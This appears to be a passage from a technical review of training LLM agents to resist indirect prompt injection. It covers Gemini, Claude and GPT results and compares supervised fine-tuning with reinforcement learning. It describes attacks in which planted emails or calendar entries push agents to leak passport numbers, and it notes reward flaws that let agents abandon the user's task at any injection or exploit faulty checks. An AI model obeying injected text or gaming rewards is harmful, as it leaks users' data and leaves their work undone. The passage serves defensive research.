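Google described its programme in May 2025 in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether a planted email or calendar entry could make Gemini send private data, such as a passport number, to an attacker. The attacker did not know the private data, and the same injected text had to work across many conversations. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

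To train Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind ran three automated searches against the model and used the results to generate thousands of working injections. For each injection, they got a good response from the model itself by following the retrieved data with a warning not to reveal private information. A second model removed responses that followed the injection or did not do what the user had asked. Meta SecAlign also trains a model on its own answers.

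Google fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and added reinforcement learning on the attacks. Shi and colleagues say little about the reinforcement learning, so their results can't show how much each kind of training contributed.

They then reran the searches against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best text from each search extracted a passport number. The tests used no safeguards outside the model. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

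| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Each successful search used between about 1,600 and 12,500 queries to Gemini 2.5. Beam search, which appends random-looking strings, almost stopped working, but the other two attacks, which write ordinary language, remained dangerous. Shi and colleagues report an average fall of about 47%, which is the average of the six differences in percentage points.

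Gemini 2.5 looked much more secure against old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections prepared against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used tools absent from the training data. Shi and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's security if they had tested only these attacks. Even the renewed attacks came from the same three search methods that had supplied the training data, so a new method might succeed more often.

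The warning alone also worked better than the training alone in the hardest case, tree search with the calendar tool. The attack success rate was 94.6% with only the training (Gemini 2.5), 10.8% with only the warning (Gemini 2.0), and 6.2% with both (Gemini 2.5). But the warning would interfere when a user wants the agent to share private data with someone they trust.

Shi and colleagues cite Gemini's high score on a public leaderboard for chat models as evidence that training did not harm its usefulness. That score is weak evidence of whether the agent can finish a task when its context contains an injection.

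### Anthropic's training for browser use

In November 2025, Anthropic said it uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to resist prompt injections in the browser. During training, Claude encounters injections in simulated web content and earns a reward when it identifies them and refuses to comply. Anthropic doesn't mention a reward for finishing the user's task in the same run. An agent that abandoned its task at every injection would still earn the reward as described, though other parts of Claude's training may discourage this.

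A later account, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, gives more detail about the attacks, which come from the company's own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Anthropic keeps these injections in a library. When a new attack works on a current model, the company adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and safeguards. Anthropic does not say whether it trains the automated attackers with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI does.

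Two safeguards surround the model. Probes scan each tool output and warn Claude when they detect a likely injection. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's request, and blocks the action if it doesn't match. The classifier resembles RETA's reasoning check, but it runs outside the model and can stop an action Claude has already chosen.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 show how much a safeguard's apparent effectiveness depends on the attacks used to test it. The November test used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. Of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded when the newest safeguards were added.

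Anthropic later tested Opus 4.5 on stronger attacks from professional testers. Of these, 17.6% succeeded against the model alone and 16.7% succeeded with the strongest safeguards available in November. The safeguards had stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the first test, but only about one twentieth in the second. The tests may differ in other ways, but the safeguards had probably learned to catch mainly the older kinds of attack. Anthropic has since extended the probes to cover more kinds of attack.

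### Results for current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an internal test and one by the security company Gray Swan. The table shows the results alongside recent ones for Anthropic's models. Only figures within the same row can be compared, because different rows come from different tests or settings.

| Test and attacker | What counts as a success | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
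| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal test, GPT-Red | Average over single attempts | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, GPT-6 Astra 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | At least one success in 15 attempts | On for Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0%, GPT-6 Astra 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | At least one success in 15 attempts | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 5.5%, Claude Opus 5 2.0% |
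| Anthropic's browser test, professional testers | Share of attacks that reach the model | None | Claude Opus 4.5 17.6%, Claude Opus 5 3.8% |
| Anthropic's browser test, professional testers | Share of attacks that reach the model | Probes and classifier | Claude Opus 5 0%, Claude Fable 5 0.3% |

Anthropic's Gray Swan figures come from its system card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The two companies give different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same number of attempts, so their sets of attacks or test settings must differ. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%.

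In Anthropic's figures, a single Gray Swan attack succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, the second figure would be about 38%. The lower result suggests that successes cluster in scenarios where the model is weak, while every attempt fails in others.

How often prompt injection succeeds also depends on the kind of software the agent uses. VentureBeat reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reported that single attempts by an adaptive Gray Swan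 attacker succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, attackers could still be able to break up to about 3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic has retired its first browser test because no attack in it succeeded against its newest models, even without safeguards, but 3.8% of a stronger set of attacks still worked on Opus 5.

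All these figures are attack success rates, and none shows whether the agent finished the user's task.

### How much of the gain comes from adversarial training

The fall from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5 is the clearest improvement in a model itself, because neither had any safeguards in that test. Anthropic had improved its injection training between the two releases. But the models also differ in general ability and in the rest of their training, so we can't credit the whole gain to the injection training. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, for example, reports large gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use.

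OpenAI says it trained Astra with an expanded version of the GPT-Red approach, but Astra's result on the Gray Swan test is harder to interpret because the tested version also had safeguards switched on. The safeguards may account for part of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5%. The proportional fall was much larger on the internal test, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but that test's attacker belongs to the same programme that supplied the training attacks.

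A model's general ability could make it more or less vulnerable to prompt injection. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to hijack, and suggested that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language. If so, their comparison with Gemini 2.0 understates how much the training helped.

Results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 suggest that more capable models sometimes resist prompt injection better, and that resistance to GPT-Red poorly predicts resistance to prompt injection in general. The internal figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the Gray Swan figures come from the Opus 5 system card.

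| Model | GPT-Red, average over single attempts | Gray Swan, 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (most capable) | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The models' ranking reverses under Gray Swan's attacks. Luna resisted OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, slightly better than Sol did, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol. One possible explanation is that all three models learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack, and that the most capable model had an advantage against unfamiliar attacks.

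Sol also did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the Gray Swan test (20.0% against 20.8%), although OpenAI's own tests showed steady improvement from one release to the next. This suggests that the newest round of training added little protection against outside attackers. It doesn't show that such training is useless, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

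A developer could measure the effect directly by training the same production model with and without injections, then having an outside attacker test both versions with the filters off. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic report no such comparison in their accounts of their training.

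## Reinforcement learning and fixed fine-tuning compared

Academic groups have come closer to comparing training methods directly on open models, but most of their experiments change several things at once. RETA differs from Meta SecAlign in its attacks, the reasoning its agent writes out and its training method, so any of these could explain its lower attack success rate (ASR). A few experiments hold the attacks or the reasoning fixed, and they suggest that reinforcement learning improves security less than one might expect and does somewhat more to keep the agent useful.

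### Two objectives applied to one bill

Suppose a developer has written out the right actions for the poisoned bill, $a^*_1, \dots, a^*_T$: open the file, pay the utility, tell the user. Let $H'_t$ be the context at step $t$ with the injection in it. Fixed fine-tuning changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid H'_t),$$

which makes each written action more probable. Reinforcement learning changes them, on average, in the direction

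$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[A(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)\Big],$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the advantage of the whole attempt. The two sums have the same form. In the first, the developer chose the actions and they all count equally. In the second, the model chose them, and the ending determines whether they become more or less probable. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, reinforcement learning amounts to supervised training on the model's own successful attempts. Subtracting a baseline also pushes the model away from its failed ones. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general study of both methods, draws the same line between learning from an expert's answers and learning from the model's own generations.

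The difference matters when a task has several good solutions. Suppose that after reading the file, the model pays the utility at once with probability 0.3, checks the balance and then pays the utility with probability 0.5, and pays the thief with probability 0.2. If the written answer is to pay at once, fixed fine-tuning pushes the probability of that action towards 1, which suppresses the harmless balance check along with the theft. A reward based on the final outcome treats both ways of paying the utility equally and discourages only the theft.

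The smallest change that removes the theft keeps the two honest routes in their original ratio, with probabilities of 0.375 and 0.625. This moves the model by $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Moving all the probability to the written answer gives a divergence of $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove the theft while disturbing less of the agent's other behaviour. Actual updates change the model more than this minimum because they tend to favour whichever successful route the model already preferred.

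### RETA's variants

In the RETA paper, He and colleagues trained several variants of Qwen3-4B and tested them on AgentDojo. The static column averages results over five attack families of 420 cases each, the Genetic Search column covers 40 cases, and benign utility (BU) covers 97 clean tasks.

| Training | Attacks in training | Task-alignment reasoning | Static ASR | Genetic Search ASR | BU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
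| None | None | No | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Supervised | Templates and RL-Hammer | No | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Supervised | Templates and RL-Hammer | Yes | 4.19% | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Reinforcement | Templates | No | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Reinforcement | RETA's attacker | No | 4.19% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA | RETA's attacker | Yes | 2.90% | 7.50% | 60.8% |

Reinforcement learning on templates did worse on all three measures than supervised training that also included RL-Hammer's attacks. The resulting model also failed 17 of the 60 clean tasks that the undefended model could complete, more than either supervised variant did. The choice of attacks can therefore matter more than the choice of training method, and reinforcement learning does not automatically preserve utility. One likely reason for the poor results is that the templates were weak. If they were the six that RETA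 uses for its warm-up, each worked on the undefended agent in at most 17% of cases. In many groups, the agent would then have resisted the attack on every attempt and learned nothing about security.

Only two comparisons in the table change one thing at a time. Adding reasoning to the supervised variant cut the static ASR from 19.6% to 4.19% and Genetic Search hijacks from 16 to 11. Replacing the templates with attacks from RETA's own attacker reduced those hijacks from 20 to 7 and restored 11 clean tasks. The last step, to full RETA, adds reasoning and separate rewards for security and utility, so its gain could come from either. No two rows differ only in whether the training was supervised.

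The rows for the supervised variant with reasoning and the reinforcement variant without reasoning have the same static ASR, 4.19%, and the same utility under attack (UA), 51.2%, though their Genetic Search and BU figures differ. Two separately trained agents could match this way by chance, but it would be unusual across 2,100 attacked runs, so one of the rows may contain an error.

The reasoning result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that an agent trained with Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning was much easier to attack when its training left out the full reasoning. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) introduces a similar supervised defence, which trains the model on both clean and attacked examples to analyse the instructions in its input before answering. Developers can therefore get the advantage of reasoning before acting without reinforcement learning, by writing the reasoning into the fixed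 training answers.

### A pilot without the right control

The supervised variant without reasoning comes from a pilot experiment that He and colleagues used to justify RETA's diversity reward. They took RL-Hammer's successful attacks, rewrote the hijacked runs as safe ones, and added them to a training set of templates. The ASR rose from 25.7% to 30.7% on an unseen family of attacks named after the InjecAgent benchmark. They concluded that the agent had learned narrow rules from a narrow set of attacks.

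However, 25.7% is the rate for the undefended model. The pilot compares an agent before and after all of its training, and does not include an agent trained only on the templates. The rise could come from the RL-Hammer attacks, the templates or supervised training in general. It could also be due to chance, because a 5-point difference on 420 cases is within the margin of error of about 6 points.

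The average over all five families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the same training helped against most of the others. That average probably makes the agent look more robust than it is, because RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered around two styles that were both among the five families tested. One was the polite note marked as an important message.

### The same attacks, trained on in two ways

*PIPETTE* comes closest to a controlled test of the two training methods. He et al. collected successful injections with three attackers, then trained separate agents on each collection, using supervised learning for some and reinforcement learning for others. The earlier comparison of attackers used the same agents, but here we can compare the methods within each collection.

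To train the supervised agents, the researchers recorded the undefended model completing a task on clean data, inserted the injection into the recording and trained the agent to take the same actions anyway. In the bill example, the agent would learn to open the file and pay $98.70 to account 4417 as if the line about the $1,000 were absent. The reinforcement learning agents chose their own actions and were trained with PIPETTE's all-or-nothing reward. Both methods also used clean tasks, and neither included RETA's reasoning checks or feedback on individual tokens.

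The table shows hijacks out of 40 cases under the most successful of three attacks, and clean tasks completed out of 97. Without a defense, Qwen3-4B completed 60 clean tasks and Llama-3.1-8B completed 39.

| Model and source of attacks | Hijacks, supervised | Hijacks, reinforcement | Clean tasks, supervised | Clean tasks, reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 6 | 11 | 48 | 53 |
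| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 5 | 19 | 52 | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's attacker | 1 | 8 | 57 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 6 | 10 | 15 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 8 | 11 | 16 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE's attacker | 2 | 4 | 29 | 34 |

In all six pairs, supervised training gave fewer hijacks (28 in total against 63), while reinforcement learning gave more completed clean tasks (258 against 217). He et al. emphasise the result on clean tasks. The result on hijacks is at least as striking, because it goes against the expectation that practising whole trajectories makes an agent more secure.

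Some agents may have been hijacked less often partly because training made them less capable. The supervised Llama agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed only 15 clean tasks, and an agent that can't finish the user's tasks will often fail to finish the attacker's too. Lost ability doesn't explain the difference between the Qwen agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks. They completed 57 and 58 clean tasks, but attacks hijacked the supervised one once and the other eight times.

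Supervised training may have done better because every attacked example includes a target action for each step, while reinforcement learning provides only a single reward for the run. The supervised agents may also have stopped early more often when they met an injection, which the comparison can't rule out because it does not report UA. Holding the attacks fixed also does not ensure that both methods received the same amount of training.

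The full PIPETTE agent on Llama, which adds reasoning and token feedback, was about as secure as the supervised agent trained on the same attacks, and completed 40 clean tasks compared with the supervised agent's 29. A supervised agent with equivalent reasoning might have closed much of the gap, but PIPETTE did not test one.

### When the reward leaves out the user's task

Peng and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained SecOPD and the methods they compared it with on the same examples. GRPO gave better security than Meta SecAlign, which trains on fixed pairs of answers, both on AgentDojo and on the single-response benchmark SEP, where static ASR was 15.0% for GRPO and 28.9% for Meta SecAlign. But GRPO averaged 83.1% on seven tests of usefulness, compared with 88.5% for Meta SecAlign and 88.1% for the undefended model.

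The reward probably explains much of the reversal. In PIPETTE, the agent had to finish the user's task to get any reward, whereas this version of GRPO rewarded any response that didn't follow the injection. Under that reward, an agent that stopped after reading the file in the bill task would count as completely successful. Half the training examples were clean and carried a penalty for drifting from the original model, but this did not prevent the loss.

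GRPO damaged some abilities more than others. The model's score fell slightly on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro (84.1% to 83.0%) and on school-level mathematics (97.7% to 97.4%). It fell further on harder mathematics (92.7% to 85.1%) and on clean AgentDojo tasks. Sampling from the current model therefore doesn't protect it from forgetting when bad behaviour can still earn reward.

Average scores can also hide particular kinds of damage. SecOPD raised the score on harder mathematics to 94.3%, but Peng and colleagues examined 46 problems that the original model had solved and the SecOPD-trained model had not. They found only four errors in mathematical reasoning. In 20 cases the model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, and in another ten it had stopped before finishing the answer.

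*RAISED* compares only fixed fine-tuning methods. It trained Gemma-4-12B on the same recorded trajectories, with the same injections in the same places, using supervised learning, DPO and self-distillation, in which the model learns to match its original version's token probabilities on clean data. Supervised learning gave a slightly lower ASR than self-distillation but reduced utility much more.

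This agrees with the worked example of the bill, where copying one written route suppresses the other honest one but copying the clean model's probabilities preserves both. Much of the utility loss in supervised training may therefore come from requiring one exact answer, rather than from using prepared contexts. If so, developers could recover some of that utility without letting the agent act during training. Using the model's own trajectories instead of a public set of tool-use examples also helped, with both DPO and self-distillation.

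### What each method costs

Fixed fine-tuning takes little compute even for large models. Chen and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign on 19,157 pairs of answers in seven hours on eight H200 processors, or 56 processor-hours. They generated the pairs once and reused them in every training run.

Reinforcement learning has to generate new attempts as the model changes. PIPETTE's defender trained for 200 steps with 12 tasks per step and six attempts per task, or 14,400 complete agent runs. The trained Qwen agent used roughly 10,000 to 45,000 tokens per clean AgentDojo task, depending on the suite. At 20,000 tokens per run, training would process nearly 300 million tokens, not counting those used by the judge model that scores the reasoning.

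Finding the attacks took PIPETTE's attacker another 18,000 agent runs, and the supervised agents trained on those attacks depended on these runs too. A developer who chooses supervised training for the agent therefore avoids the 14,400 defending runs but still needs the attacking ones. StruQ and SecAlign avoid both by inserting stray instructions, which leaves them weak against attackers who adapt.

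Reinforcement learning also requires an environment in which the agent can act during training. RETA and PIPETTE both rely on AgentDyn's 60 simulated user tasks. Recordings of tool use are far more plentiful. Wang and colleagues selected their 402 user tasks from TOUCAN, a public collection of 1.5 million recorded tool-use trajectories. They considered reinforcement learning promising because the agent gathers its own varied experience, but cited the expense of building environments and training in them as an obstacle.

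Every simulated task also needs an automatic check of how it ended, and such checks are easy to get wrong. SEP's official test counts an attack as successful if the response contains a particular string. Peng and colleagues found this unreliable, so they asked two language models three times each and counted a success only if all six answers agreed. An occasional error in a check makes a benchmark score slightly inaccurate, but training can amplify the same error when the check determines the reward, because the model learns to produce whatever the check wrongly accepts. Finer rewards for RETA would need more detailed checks, which is partly why He and colleagues left them to future work.

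Fixed data can contain shortcuts too, as when SecAlign's model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. But the developer can correct the examples and rerun the training with little compute. A flaw in a reward may become apparent only after the agent has learned to exploit it, and correcting it means generating all the attempts again.

Reinforcement learning may also give less predictable results. On Qwen3-4B, the worst-case ASR ranged from 20.0% to 47.5% for PIPETTE's reinforcement agents and from 2.5% to 15.0% for its supervised ones, depending on the source of the attacks. SecAlign gave nearly the same result across five random seeds. But PIPETTE reports only one agent for each combination, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from the attacks and how much from chance differences between runs.

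### Choosing a method

Fixed fine-tuning is the better choice when a model has a narrow job that ends in one response, as CaMeL's quarantined model does. The model takes no later steps in which it could recover or go wrong, so training on whole tasks adds little. Fixed fine-tuning also suits a developer who has recordings but no simulator. It works especially well when a stronger model can supply the recordings, as in CoER's final stage.

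The PIPETTE results also favour supervised training where a hijack would do far more harm than an unfinished task, provided the training attacks are strong and varied. Reinforcement learning makes more sense for an agent that handles long tasks with many possible solutions, if the developer can simulate those tasks and check both whether the agent finished and whether it was hijacked. It is also an option when there is no stronger model to imitate.

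Most systems in this field use supervised training first, then reinforcement learning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that carry out research tasks, describes the same sequence, with supervised examples teaching basic skills first. Expert recordings are expensive to collect by hand, so developers usually copy successful runs from a stronger model or train repeatedly on the model's own output.

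The first stage is useful because a defender trained with GRPO, like an attacker, needs groups with mixed results. With PIPETTE's groups of six, an agent that succeeds in 2% of attempts produces a mixed group about 11% of the time. If supervised training first raises its success rate to 30%, about 88% of groups are mixed, and far fewer agent runs are wasted.

The imitation warm-up before reinforcement learning can be small: RETA used 2,000 examples and PIPETTE used 384, in both cases generated by the undefended model itself. The two stages may improve different things, since in ARLAS imitation produced most of the gain in ordinary competence and reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in security.

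The warm-up also makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning contributed. In PIPETTE's ablation, the step that added reasoning introduced both supervised demonstrations of the reasoning and a reward for it. Training an agent on the demonstrations without the reasoning reward would have shown how much of the gain came from imitation.
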